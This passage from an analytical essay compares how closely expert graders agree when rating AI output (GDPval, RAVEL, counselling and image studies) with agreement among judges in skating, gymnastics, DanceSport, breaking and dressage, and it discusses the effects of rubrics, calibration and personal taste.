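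Those shares come from very different tasks, but they show how much the possible benefit of training could vary. If only a third of the variance in the free dance was occasion noise, training that removed the rest could raise how often two judges put a pair of couples in the same order from 86% to about 91% for the whole field, and from 60% to about 68% for the couples in fourth to thirteenth place. If all of the variance was occasion noise, training the judges to share a standard would not raise either figure.

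A skating federation could test fairly easily how consistently a judge marks the same jump. Judges already practise on video, so the federation could hide a few repeated jumps among the clips, much as Hodgson hid repeated wines. Few judges would notice that they had marked the same jump twice, because thirty double Axels are much easier to confuse than thirty free dances.

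## How far experts agree about AI output

Researchers who study AI output seldom have experts unknowingly grade the same item twice. Their agreement figures therefore combine differences in experts' private standards with occasion noise, the variation in one expert's grades for the same item. Some figures also include differences in how harshly experts grade overall. The studies use different scales and statistics, so "71% agreement" in one and "a kappa of 0.58" in another can describe about the same amount of noise.

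### Professional work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, which call for finished work such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, both unlabeled. They considered whether the work was correct, and often its style, layout and appearance too. Comparisons took more than an hour on average.

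Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time. An automated grader based on OpenAI's GPT-5 model agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time.

The 70.8% agreement rate counts a tie against a preference as half an agreement, so it is not the share of comparisons on which two experts reached the same verdict. A verdict scores 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two scores. Suppose that out of 100 pairs of verdicts, 61 match, 19 are opposite and 20 pair a tie with a preference. The agreement rate is then 61 + 10, or 71%, although the experts gave the same verdict only 61% of the time.

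Ties make it harder to compare these results with studies in which graders have to choose. Counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement has little effect on the comparison, since an expert who saw no difference and had to pick would agree with a colleague about half the time. But two ties count as full agreement, even though two experts who both saw no difference would match only half the time if they had to pick. If both experts called a tie in 4% of cases, the agreement rate for forced choices would be 68.8%.

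By the usual formula for pairs, 70.8% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.61 between two experts. That formula assumes that either item is equally likely to win, but the human professional was the favourite in most comparisons. Among the models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, while Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6%. If a model wins 35% of the time and there are no ties, 70.8% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.55. With ties included, the correlation is probably between 0.5 and 0.6.

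Experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Much of that agreement requires no fine judgement. Two graders who each picked GPT-4o's work at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons, while two who picked a model's work at random half the time would agree on 50%. This kind of agreement therefore falls as models catch up with professionals.

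A follow-up exercise gives a similar figure without ties. Other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, and in 23% of their ratings they judged GPT-5's work better. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If experts would overturn as many of GPT-5's wins as its losses, they would disagree on 2 × 0.61 × 0.23, or 28%, of comparisons and agree on 72%. True agreement may be a little lower, because only one of the reviewers' four options let them reject the first expert's verdict.

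The experts may also have recognised that some of the work was made by AI, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. If experts share an opinion of AI work in general, recognising it would make them agree more often without making them better judges of quality.

### Fiction and other writing

Graders can agree much more closely than this about writing. For *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with a background in writing used a 1-to-5 scale to score nine AI models' attempts at each of 200 writing tasks. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 23 were studying for a master's or a doctorate, and seven came from engineering rather than the humanities or social sciences. Two people scored each text, and their scores correlated at 0.87, with a kappa of 0.71.

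Graders agreed as much as they did partly because their instructions settled many of the scores. When the model filled a gap in a text, graders had a reference passage that counted as a 4. They had to give a score below 3 to any output with an error from a list that included factual mistakes, pointless repetition and mixed languages. Careful readers will usually spot the same errors of this kind, even if they disagree about the prose.

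The texts also varied widely in quality. Feng and colleagues drew them from 14 models. An automated judge gave these models average scores from 3.5 to 7.7 out of 10 for writing a complete text. The five graders who agreed best with the others re-checked the graders' scores before release. If the published correlation includes their corrections, it overstates how closely two ordinary graders agree.

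Experts agree less about literary merit. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists kappas of about 0.27 to 0.66 for the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues developed this test of 14 pass-or-fail questions and had ten creative writers apply it to 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by language models. That mix should have made agreement easier than it would be for AI stories alone.

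If writers pass half of the stories on a question, a kappa of 0.27 means that two of them give the same verdict on about 64% of stories, and a kappa of 0.66 means 83%. If they pass 80% of the stories, the same kappas mean 77% and 89%.

Even people who write humour for a living often disagree about it. Spangher and colleagues list an alpha of 0.40 for joke writers and a kappa of 0.19 for comedians. Alpha and kappa are different statistics, so these figures don't show that comedians agree less than joke writers do. If the alpha treats the ratings as points on a numerical scale, two joke writers would put about 63% of pairs of jokes in the same order.

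Readers can agree about a quality of comic writing even when it is hard to describe in a rubric. Spangher and colleagues tested something close to this with about 1,200 concepts. One language model labelled texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and a second model tried to work out the rule from the labels. The models had persistent trouble with concepts such as "comic voice", which depend on identity and awareness of social groups, but people showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that were hard for the models.

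Agreement is also low when two stories are close in quality. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), three annotators compared 20 pairs of story continuations by two versions of one model. The researchers expected these pairs to be the hardest in the study to tell apart. Agreement was only "fair", which usually means a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4. It was highest for creativity and overall quality and lowest for language, perhaps because the two versions shared an underlying model and differed little in language. With only 20 pairs, though, the ranking of the criteria could be chance.

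Crowdworkers tend to grade stories unreliably. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes HANNA, a collection of 1,056 short stories, most by ten older story-writing programs. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored each story on six criteria, and the reliability of their average scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.56. If three workers scored each story, the reliability of a single worker's scores was about 0.12 to 0.30.

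Agreement among crowdworkers is far below the 0.87 for people with a background in writing, but the two groups graded different texts by different rules. Both groups would have to grade the same items to isolate the effect of expertise.

### Empathy and counselling

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts scored 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They used 21 criteria from four frameworks, with scales of three, five or seven points. The supporters were people, not AI, but a developer might use the same criteria to assess a chatbot.

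The median weighted kappa between two experts was 0.58, but the criteria differed greatly:

| Criterion | Weighted kappa between pairs of experts |
|---|---|
| Explores the other person's experiences and feelings | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Gives practical advice | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Encourages the other person to say more | 0.62 to 0.73 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| Validates emotions | 0.25 to 0.58 |
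| Writes fluently | 0.11 to 0.41 |

The experts agreed most about behaviour that was clearly visible in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. They agreed less when they had to judge what the supporter had understood or how the other person would feel. The low agreement on fluency is surprising, because fluency seems easier to judge than empathy. Most of the replies may have been fluent enough that there was little real difference for the experts to agree on.

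Crowdworkers' scores agreed much less with the experts', with a median kappa of 0.33, and were higher on average for 18 of the 21 criteria. Even with an hour of training for one of the frameworks, the crowdworkers did worse than the experts. So expertise made a difference on this task, although the crowdworkers may also have made less effort.

Agreement among the experts doesn't show that they knew which replies helped. Some of the people who had asked for support rated the replies they received. On six of the nine criteria these recipients rated, crowdworkers agreed with them more closely (a median kappa of 0.33) than experts did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that recipients and crowdworkers may both have been too generous, which would make their ratings look alike.

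Single-expert reliability was much lower for complete AI counselling sessions. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts, 11 of them with at least ten years of experience, scored 18 sessions in Japanese in which one AI model played the counsellor and another the client. Each session received eight to ten ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 with half points. The reliability of one expert's score was between 0.20 and 0.26 for overall quality, empathy, partnership with the client and encouraging the client to talk about change.

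The experts had no joint training for the task. In earlier research on similar scales, graders trained for about 40 hours, but their reliability on some scales was still only fair. Training might therefore have raised agreement here, though probably not to a high level on every scale.

The sessions also didn't differ much in quality. The published averages and standard deviations imply that all the overall scores together had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. With a reliability between 0.20 and 0.26, differences between sessions would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, and noise about 0.7 (their squares add). That noise is large compared with the differences the experts were trying to detect, though not huge on a five-point scale.

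Reliability was only 0.03 for "softening sustain talk", which means responding well when a client argues against changing. Experts described the simulated clients as compliant and repetitive, and rated their naturalness 4.65 out of 10 on average. The clients hardly ever argued, so the AI counsellors had little chance to show this skill. The near-zero figure is therefore weak evidence of how far experts would agree if they could see it.

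The panel's average scores were more reliable, at 0.79 to 0.84 for the other four measures. Those figures match what the Spearman-Brown formula gives for all 15 experts. A typical session had only nine ratings, which would lower the panel's reliability to about 0.69 to 0.76. Kiuchi and colleagues advise against treating the published figures as the reliability of the actual session averages.

A smaller study of AI therapy supports the same conclusion. For *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026) recruited eight reviewers, including two professors, three graduate students in psychology and two industry practitioners. The reviewers read three AI conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that helps people examine unhelpful thoughts. They rated each response from 0 to 4 on how strongly each of three techniques appeared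 in it.

Alpha ranged from −0.01 to 0.43. In all but one of the comparisons within a conversation, reviewers agreed less about validation (acknowledging the user's feelings) than about the other techniques. They agreed best about questions that prompt users to examine their own thinking, with an alpha of 0.43 in one conversation. Experts also agreed well about questions in the empathy ratings. Questions are easier to spot than validation, which can look much like ordinary politeness.

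The reviewers then said whether they would keep each response, replace it with one that used another technique, or accept neither. Their kappas were between 0.02 and 0.12. Given how often they chose each option, this means two reviewers made the same choice for roughly 38% to 51% of responses, compared with 36% to 45% expected by chance. Sinha and colleagues conclude that judging which response is therapeutically appropriate is inherently subjective. But the reviewers may have had few clear differences to judge, because there were only three conversations and all the responses came from models that write fluent, sympathetic prose.

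### Images

People also agree less about pictures when the competitors are close. For *LogiStory* (2026), 30 annotators assessed eight methods of turning a story into a series of images. Alpha was 0.82 for whether the pictures conveyed cause and effect, 0.78 for whether characters and objects stayed consistent, 0.70 for how readable the story was and 0.60 for aesthetic appeal.

The researchers suspected that some of the methods produced images that looked too similar, so they repeated the analysis with four more distinct methods. Alpha for aesthetic appeal rose to 0.86, slightly above the 0.84 for readability, and the other two figures rose to 0.94 and 0.90. The earlier result for aesthetic appeal may therefore not mean that taste is more personal than narrative logic.

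If the annotators' noise stayed the same, the rise from 0.60 to 0.86 means that the variance in real appeal roughly quadrupled, so the typical difference between items about doubled. Dropping methods whose pictures looked alike could plausibly have done this. Much of the apparent gap between aesthetic and narrative judgements therefore came from the choice of items. An artist choosing between two polished images from leading models faces a comparison more like those in the first analysis, and the images may be even more alike.

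### Nine annotators who almost always agreed

The highest figure comes from *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026). Nine annotators scored 300 answers from a version of GPT-2, a small, early language model, on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between pairs of annotators averaged 0.967, and the lowest was 0.939.

The obvious explanation for the agreement is that the answers varied widely in quality. A model as weak as GPT-2 gets many questions wrong, and 40% of the questions were about facts or mathematics, where an answer is often clearly right or wrong. Only a fifth were writing tasks.

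But range can't be the whole explanation. The annotators must also have been remarkably precise. At a correlation of 0.967, real differences between answers produce about 29 times as much variance as noise does. If the true quality of the answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard deviation of each annotator's noise would be less than 5 points. Even with the widest possible range, where half of the answers deserve 0 and half deserve 100, it would be only about 9 points.

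The nine annotators hardly differed in severity either. Their average had an absolute-agreement reliability of 0.996, which is what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts from a single-annotator reliability of 0.967 if no annotator is stricter than another. People who score independently on a 100-point scale usually differ somewhat in how high they score overall.

Agreement about writing could be weaker than the pooled result for all five kinds of question, but it is probably not very weak. Even if all the noise came from the writing answers, two annotators' scores for those answers would still correlate at about 0.83, assuming the scores varied as widely as those for the other answers.

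The scores from two automated judges, both small language models, are also hard to reconcile with a wide range of answer quality. They correlated with the human average at only 0.28 and 0.34. If most answers had been either clearly good or clearly broken, even a mediocre judge should have come closer. The correlations were higher on factual questions, at 0.59 and 0.68, but only 0.16 and 0.13 on writing. The judges may have been poor, or the annotators may have shared something the judges lacked, such as reference answers. Without separate agreement figures for the writing tasks, the 0.967 is weak evidence about how far people agree on matters of taste.

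### The figures on one scale

Most of these results can be roughly converted into a correlation between two graders and a rate of agreement on pairs. Weighted kappa with squared distances and alpha that accounts for the size of disagreements are both close to the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation. Both count differences in how severe graders are as disagreement, so the pair figures based on them are slightly too low.

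| Study | What people graded | Graders | Correlation between two graders | Pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari | Short answers, mixed tasks | Nine annotators | 0.97 | 92% |
| Feng and colleagues | Writing in many genres | 36 people with a writing background, mostly graduate students | 0.87 | 84% |
| *LogiStory*, four distinct methods | Aesthetic appeal of image stories | 30 annotators | 0.86 | 83% |
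| *LogiStory*, all eight methods | Aesthetic appeal of image stories | 30 annotators | 0.60 | 70% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Empathy in human replies | Three experts | 0.58 (0.11 to 0.84) | 70% (54% to 82%) |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work | Experts in each occupation | 0.5 to 0.6 | About 70% |
| Sinha and colleagues | Techniques in AI therapy | Eight academics, students and practitioners | −0.01 to 0.43 | 50% to 64% |
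| *The Reader is the Metric*, on HANNA | Short stories | Crowdworkers | 0.12 to 0.30, if three per story | 54% to 60% |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | AI counselling sessions | 15 counselling experts | 0.20 to 0.26 | 56% to 58% |

The pair rates apply to two items drawn at random from each study's own material, except for professional work, where experts always compared a model's output with a human's.

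Several results can't be placed on this scale. The kappas for the Torrance test come from pass-or-fail marks, which leave most pairs of stories tied. The kappas for the comedians and for the therapy reviewers' choices between responses don't show how those graders would rank two items. A label such as "fair" for agreement on the story continuations covers too wide a range to convert. The joke writers' alpha of 0.40 would fit between the therapy and professional-work rows only if it comes from a numerical scale.

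None of these studies gives a separate agreement figure for AI video or music. Some of the professional tasks involved video or audio files, but the 70.8% that Patwardhan and colleagues report covers all the kinds of work together. The annotators of the illustrated stories can stand in for ordinary viewers of images, but there is no evidence that they were trained in art or design, so their agreement tells us little about how far professional illustrators would agree.

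Expertise doesn't explain the order of the table. Practising counsellors are at the bottom, below a group that includes students. The people with a writing background are near the top, though most of them are still at university. The comparison of empathy ratings suggests that experts agree with each other more than crowdworkers do when both grade the same material. Across studies, the precision of the questions and how much the output varies in quality seem to matter more than the graders' credentials. A developer who wants experts to agree more often could start by making the criteria more specific.

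## Whether the skating figure applies to AI output

Skating judges have a rulebook, an examination and years of practice at giving marks. Most people who grade AI output have no comparable preparation, so it is tempting to treat agreement among skating judges as the most that AI graders could achieve. The argument has three premises:

- Skating judges agree about as closely as training can make people agree about the quality of a performance.
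- People who grade AI output have less training in grading than skating judges.
- Less training in grading means less agreement.

If all three are true, experts who grade AI output can't agree more closely than skating judges do.

Taken literally, the conclusion is false, because annotators agreed more closely about GPT-2's answers than two judges did about the 2026 Olympic free dance. The annotators' scores correlated at 0.97 and the judges' totals at 0.91. The skating figure also depends on which couples are included, and was only 0.30 among those in fourth to thirteenth place. A defender of the argument could reply that GPT-2's answers may have differed more in quality than the skaters did, and that a fair comparison needs items that vary equally. This version of the argument is harder to dismiss, and it depends mostly on the premise that training is what limits agreement. Other judged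 sports help to test that premise, because their judges are also experienced but work under very different rules.

### Gymnastics judges, one at a time

The highest published figures for agreement among judges come from artistic gymnastics, where judges take fixed deductions for listed faults. In *Analysis Results Judging World Championships in Men's Artistic Gymnastics*, Atiković, Delaš Kalinski and colleagues (2011) studied the scores of 176 gymnasts in the qualifying round of the 2009 championships and found Cronbach's alpha values from 0.94 to 0.98.

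Alpha describes the whole panel. Turning the Spearman-Brown formula around gives the figure for one judge on a panel of k:

single-judge reliability = alpha ÷ (k − (k − 1) × alpha)

For six judges, an alpha of 0.94 corresponds to an average correlation between two judges of 0.94 ÷ (6 − 5 × 0.94), or 0.72, and an alpha of 0.98 corresponds to 0.89. Two judges whose scores correlate this closely would put between 76% and 85% of pairs of routines in the same order.

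Two other studies give reliabilities for single judges. *Is the Quality of Judging in Women Artistic Gymnastics Equivalent* (Bučar Pajek, Čuk and colleagues, 2013) reports 0.57 to 0.95 for the women's events at the 2011 European Championships in Berlin. *Reliability and Validity of Judging in Men's Artistic Gymnastics* (Leskošek, Čuk and colleagues) reports 0.62 to 0.95 for the 2009 University Games in Belgrade. The highest of these are close to skating's 0.91 for a full field. Gymnastics looks far more reliable than skating only when the alpha for a whole gymnastics panel is compared with the correlation between two skating judges.

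Much of the variation in reliability within gymnastics comes from how widely the gymnasts' scores are spread. In the women's vault final, single-judge reliability was 0.90 in Berlin and 0.30 in Belgrade, although the judges were about equally accurate. The judge furthest from the official scores differed from them by an average of 0.14 points in Berlin and 0.16 in Belgrade. But the official scores had a standard deviation of 0.43 points in Berlin and only 0.14 in Belgrade, so errors of similar size affected the ranking far more in Belgrade.

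A single bad routine can change the figure almost as much. Eight men competed in the high bar final in Belgrade, and one of them scored far below the rest. The first two judges' scores correlated at 0.95 with him included and at −0.33 without him. Leskošek and colleagues calculate that leaving him out would lower the panel's reliability from 0.98 to 0.63. For a single judge, that means a fall from 0.89 to about 0.22.

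### When the criteria are vaguer

The range of ability differs so much between events that a comparison within one panel is better evidence about criteria. At the 2011 World Championships in Tokyo, five judges recorded their artistry deductions on the balance beam separately from their other deductions. Bučar Pajek, Kovač and colleagues compared the two sets of deductions for 194 gymnasts in *The Judging of Artistry Components in Female Gymnastics*. The average correlation between judges was 0.60 for artistry and 0.73 for the other deductions.

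These are values of Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.60 means the judges order 80% of pairs the same way, and 0.73 means about 87%. These taus correspond to ordinary correlations of roughly 0.81 and 0.91, so the artistry judging was much more consistent than it would seem from the 0.60 alone.

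The judges differed widely in severity. The rules allowed a deduction of 0.1 for "insufficient variation in rhythm" without defining how much variation was enough. One judge applied the deduction to 171 gymnasts and another to 37. Even if those 37 were all among the 171, the two judges would have agreed on only about 27% of the routines. Vague criteria evidently let each judge set their own threshold.

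The gap between 0.60 and 0.73 may overstate how much vagueness affects the way judges rank gymnasts. The artistry total is the sum of a few coarse deductions, while the other total includes many more. Random errors partly cancel in a longer sum, as they do in a larger panel.

DanceSport, or competitive ballroom dancing, gives judges looser guidance than gymnastics does. In *Reliability of Judging in DanceSport*, Premelč, Vučković and colleagues (2019) asked 18 judges to mark the 12 best couples from an international competition. The judges had an average of 19.6 years of experience, and all had competed, attended seminars on the scoring system and taken its annual exam. Their overall marks correlated at only 0.48. Two of the study's other statistics suggest slightly higher agreement. The consistency of a single judge's marks was 0.57, and Kendall's W implies an average rank correlation of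 about 0.56. Even with a correlation of 0.57, two judges would agree on which of two couples was better only 69% of the time.

*Reliability of judging in Olympic breaking at the 2024 Paris games* attributes the low agreement in DanceSport partly to judges having to watch at least six couples at once. That can't explain this result, because the judges watched each couple dance alone on video. The narrow range of ability is a better explanation, since all 12 couples were good enough to reach the later rounds. The scale also contributed. One judge's marks averaged 5.77 out of 10 and another's 8.53. Counting those differences as error lowers single-judge reliability from 0.57 to 0.36, which implies that differences in the judges' severity produced about 37% of the variance in the marks, about as much as real differences between couples did. In the Olympic free dance, differences in severity produced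 about 1%.

A DanceSport federation could probably remove much of the difference in how harshly judges mark by showing them example performances for each mark. That would matter in competition, where different groups of judges mark different criteria, but it would do little to make the judges rank the couples alike. More precise criteria might help with that. The judges' marks correlated at about 0.60 for technique and for moving to the music, but at 0.46 for partnering and 0.49 for choreography and performance. Premelč and colleagues suggest that the technical criteria are more detailed, while each judge has to define good choreography for themselves.

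Breaking (competitive breakdancing) complicates this explanation. At the 2024 Olympics, nine judges compared two dancers at a time by moving a slider towards the better one in each of five categories. The rules listed what to look for, such as body control or spontaneity, but not how to tell good from very good. In the 32 men's battles, single-judge reliability was 0.21 to 0.29 for technique, vocabulary, execution and musicality, but 0.45 for originality, which sounds like the most subjective category.

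Sato, who carried out the analysis, suggests that side-by-side comparison suits artistic qualities and that judges may have responded to the crowd's excitement. If they did, the crowd pushed all nine judges in the same direction, and some of their agreement wasn't independent. A simpler explanation is that the dancers probably differed more in originality than in technique. The published spreads imply that the real differences between dancers had a standard deviation of about 1.0 point for technique and 1.6 for originality, while the noise in one judge's scores was similar for both, at about 2.0 and 1.7 points.

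| What the judges marked | Published figure | Correlation between two judges | Pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's gymnastics, 2009 World Championships | Alpha of 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.72 to 0.89 | 76% to 85% |
| Women's gymnastics, 2011 European Championships | Single-judge reliability | 0.57 to 0.95 | 69% to 90% |
| Men's gymnastics, 2009 University Games | Single-judge reliability | 0.62 to 0.95 | 71% to 90% |
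| Balance beam, deductions other than artistry | Tau of 0.73 | About 0.91 | 87% |
| Balance beam, artistry | Tau of 0.60 | About 0.81 | 80% |
| DanceSport, overall marks | Correlation and consistency | 0.48 to 0.57 | 66% to 69% |
| Olympic breaking, five categories | Single-judge reliability | 0.21 to 0.45 | 57% to 65% |

The judges in every row had experience of top competitions, so experience alone doesn't produce high agreement. The order of the rows fits the idea that precise criteria produce it, but the sports also differed in how evenly matched the competitors were, which could also explain the order. The beam and DanceSport results are stronger evidence because the same judges marked the same performances using both more and less precise criteria.

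### Dressage and the trouble with excellence

In dressage, riders guide horses through set movements, and judges mark how well each horse performs. Heiniger and Mercier analysed 39,544 marks from 7,672 performances at Grand Prix level. Unlike judges in the other seven sports they studied, dressage judges agreed most about average performances and differed more the better the performance was.

The pattern appeared wherever dressage judges sat around the arena, so their different viewpoints don't explain it. Artistic freedom doesn't seem to explain it either, because the pattern was weaker in freestyle events set to music. An analysis firm found the same pattern for single movements, where judges do not agree on what a pirouette worth 9 out of 10 looks like. Heiniger and Mercier conclude that dressage judges fundamentally disagree about what makes a performance better than average, perhaps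 because the guidelines are too vague.

A list of faults helps judges agree about poor work, but they need a shared idea of excellence to agree about work without faults. Instructions for grading AI writing also often focus on faults, such as factual mistakes and repetition. If AI graders resemble dressage judges, they will disagree more as models improve.

That would add to the effect of range restriction. Suppose the quality of a set of stories has a standard deviation of 1.0, and the noise in each editor's judgments has a standard deviation of 0.5. Two editors will agree on which story is better in about 80% of pairs. If better models halve the spread in quality, agreement falls to 67%. If the noise also rises to 0.7, because the remaining differences are matters of taste, agreement falls to 61%.

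### What rubrics and calibration achieve

Experts can agree about AI output more closely than judges do in any of these sports if the rubric is precise enough. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, tested AI models on professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, charts, scans and maps. For 50 of the tasks, three experts independently checked a model's work against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% expected by chance.

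Singh and colleagues say they expected this result because the criteria are factual checks, such as on a calculated value or a required field. One task is to write a report ranking the five best council buildings in Nottingham for rooftop solar panels, and any careful expert can check whether the report lists the right buildings. Easy items don't explain the result, because the experts judged only criteria with a high weight and the researchers removed some redundant passes. The figure may not apply to style or layout, which the selection mostly left out.

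Other professionals who compared whole pieces of work for GDPval agreed 70.8% of the time. The tasks were different, but both studies used experienced people from the relevant occupations, so a difference in training is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most of the gap is probably due to how precise the question was. This comparison is the clearest evidence against the premise that people with less training in grading agree less.

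Experts can still disagree about which work is better despite the 99.8% agreement. Each rubric has about 71 criteria, which one expert wrote and weighted and a second reviewed. Other experts might have chosen different weights. Suppose one report meets 90% of the criteria for accuracy and 60% of those for presentation, while another meets 80% and 85%. An expert who gives accuracy three times the weight of presentation scores the first report higher, by 82.5% to 81.25%. An expert who weights them equally scores the second higher, by 82.5% to 75%. The two experts prefer different reports even though they agree on which criteria each report meets. A rubric can therefore move disagreement from the grading to the writing of the rubric, which the agreement figure doesn't measure.

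Studies of humour show the same contrast between precise and open questions. In studies that Spangher and colleagues list, three annotators who sorted the humour in videos into regular and dark reached an alpha of 0.72, while crowdworkers who rated how funny 10,000 texts were reached 0.12. Some of the gap may come from the crowdworkers' lower effort, but it is also much easier to agree on whether a joke is dark than on whether it is funny. Expertise doesn't remove this problem. Academic peer reviewers are usually specialists, yet a review of 48 studies of peer review, which Spangher and colleagues also list, found an average kappa of 0.17 and an average intraclass correlation of 0.34.

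Calibration, in which graders score the same examples and discuss their differences, seems to help less than a factual rubric. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), two education specialists rated how well people resolved conflicts and managed projects in group chats with AI teammates. The researchers had revised the rubric wherever experts found it ambiguous or disagreed, and the raters went through several rounds of calibration. Their kappas still ranged only from 0.45 to 0.64.

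The task was difficult partly because raters had to decide whether a conversation contained any evidence of the skill. For example, a person can't show much skill at resolving conflicts if nobody argues. The raters were also grading people, not AI output, though the task is close to grading a chatbot's social skills. Globerson and colleagues don't report the level of agreement before the calibration, so it's unclear whether the calibration helped a great deal or hardly at all.

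### What experts say about their own standards

Calibration works best if experts can explain how they judge. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations are informative. Nine experts, three from language research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals that AI systems had written from patents. They then described their backgrounds and criteria and explained some of their scores. Lin and colleagues edited a language model to imitate each expert and measured how often its score exactly matched the expert's.

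Given only the expert's background, the model matched about 29% of scores on average. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered the average to about 26%, with accuracy falling for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 points. When the reasons were added too, the model was again less accurate for seven experts than with the background alone.

Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words. The experts also filled in the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so some may have described how they think they judge instead of how they had judged the proposals.

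The experiment is weak evidence for either explanation, because the model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that may have made poor use of the extra text. On innovativeness, it matched the experts' scores 4% of the time, while random guessing on a ten-point scale would match about 10% of the time. The model was probably scoring much higher or lower than the experts throughout, and counting exact matches can't distinguish that from a failure to understand their standards. A better test would give one expert's criteria to another expert, or to a current model, and count how often they put proposals in the same order as the first expert.

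About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. All these percentages are multiples of one-eighth, so the sample could be as small as eight scores. If the sample is representative, each expert's occasion noise had a standard deviation of about half a point, and no statement of criteria could have predicted that part of the scores.

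### Error or a difference in taste

Some disagreement will remain after a developer writes the best rubric they can and calibrates the graders. Developers usually treat it as error and average it away, as skating does. A competition needs a single winner, and the ISU has the authority to decide what counts as good skating, so a judge who prefers something else is wrong under the rules.

A developer whose model writes stories for millions of readers has no such authority to appeal to. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement among annotators can reflect real differences in interpretation. Davani and colleagues made a similar case in 2022 about subjective language tasks, where a majority vote can erase differences between annotators. Lin and colleagues extend the argument to experts, who may hold different but equally reasonable standards.

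Averaging ratings can hide information that a developer needs. If ten editors all give one story a 4 out of 7 but split evenly between 1 and 7 on another, both stories average 4. The first story is mediocre, while half of the second story's readers may love it. Adding more editors would make the average more precise but wouldn't show this difference.

A person's past scores can help predict how that person will differ from the group on a new item if disagreement reflects taste, but not if it is only error. Higashi (2026) tested this in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, using ten public datasets and about 20,000 raters. Higashi first predicted each person's ratings from the average of other people's, then adjusted the prediction using a small sample of the person's own ratings.

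For the attractiveness of faces, 20 personal ratings raised the correlation with the person's other ratings from 0.590 to 0.622. For artworks, the correlation rose by 0.092, about three times as much. The improvement also carried over to faces and artworks the person had never rated, which random error could not produce.

Higashi also found that people judging faces mostly valued the same qualities but gave them different weights. With art, 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the group on whether they preferred abstract or figurative work. If two paintings differed only in that respect, two people chosen at random would agree 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²), even if everyone judged without noise. Far fewer people leaned the opposite way when a different group rated the same artworks, so that share depends on the raters as well as the art.

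However, people can disagree without having opposite tastes. The average rating of a joke was a poor guide to how funny any one person found it, with a correlation of 0.34, but allowing for reversed preferences hardly improved the predictions, so people's senses of humor seem to differ without being opposed.

Earlier research also found that how much personal taste affects judgments depends on what people are judging. Hönekopp attributed about half of the variance in judgments of attractiveness to personal taste. According to *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025), Vessel and colleagues found that people largely share their preferences for real-world scenes but differ much more about unfamiliar, visually varied images. Martinez, Funk and Todorov separated the effects of the picture, the observer and the observer's reaction to that particular picture, and had people repeat their ratings to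 stabilize the estimates. Differences between the pictures explained some of the variance for faces, while personal reactions to individual pictures mattered for both faces and objects.

By analogy, experts might agree more about an AI-made photograph of a kitchen for a property listing than about an AI-made abstract print. But nearly all the raters in these studies were ordinary viewers saying what they liked. Skating judges have to apply the ISU's criteria regardless of their own taste, and professional editors can often recognise a good romance novel without enjoying romance. Personal taste should therefore matter less among experts who judge for a stated purpose, though none of these studies measured how much less.

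People's taste also varies from day to day. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) had 30 people in their twenties rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5 and later rate some of them again. An AI system that had interviewed each person and seen many of their ratings predicted the rest with an average error of 0.55 points. The people's second ratings differed from their first by more than that. Other participants, who had seen the same ratings and a summary of the interview, made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because their own taste influenced their guesses.

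The AI system did not necessarily understand people's taste better than they did themselves, because a second rating adds new occasion noise and a prediction of stable taste does not. Other participants predicted poorly, which suggests that private taste is real and hard for another person to imitate. The differences between a person's two ratings show that some disagreement is noise.

A developer can have each expert grade some outputs twice to separate stable disagreement between experts from inconsistency in each expert's own grades. The developer may want to keep the stable disagreement, but it isn't always legitimate, since an expert can misread the instructions the same way every time.

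Training editors to apply the same standard can remove stable differences between them, but someone first has to choose that standard. If a company trains its graders to prefer plain prose, they will agree more often even if half of its customers prefer ornate prose.

### When the skating figure would fit

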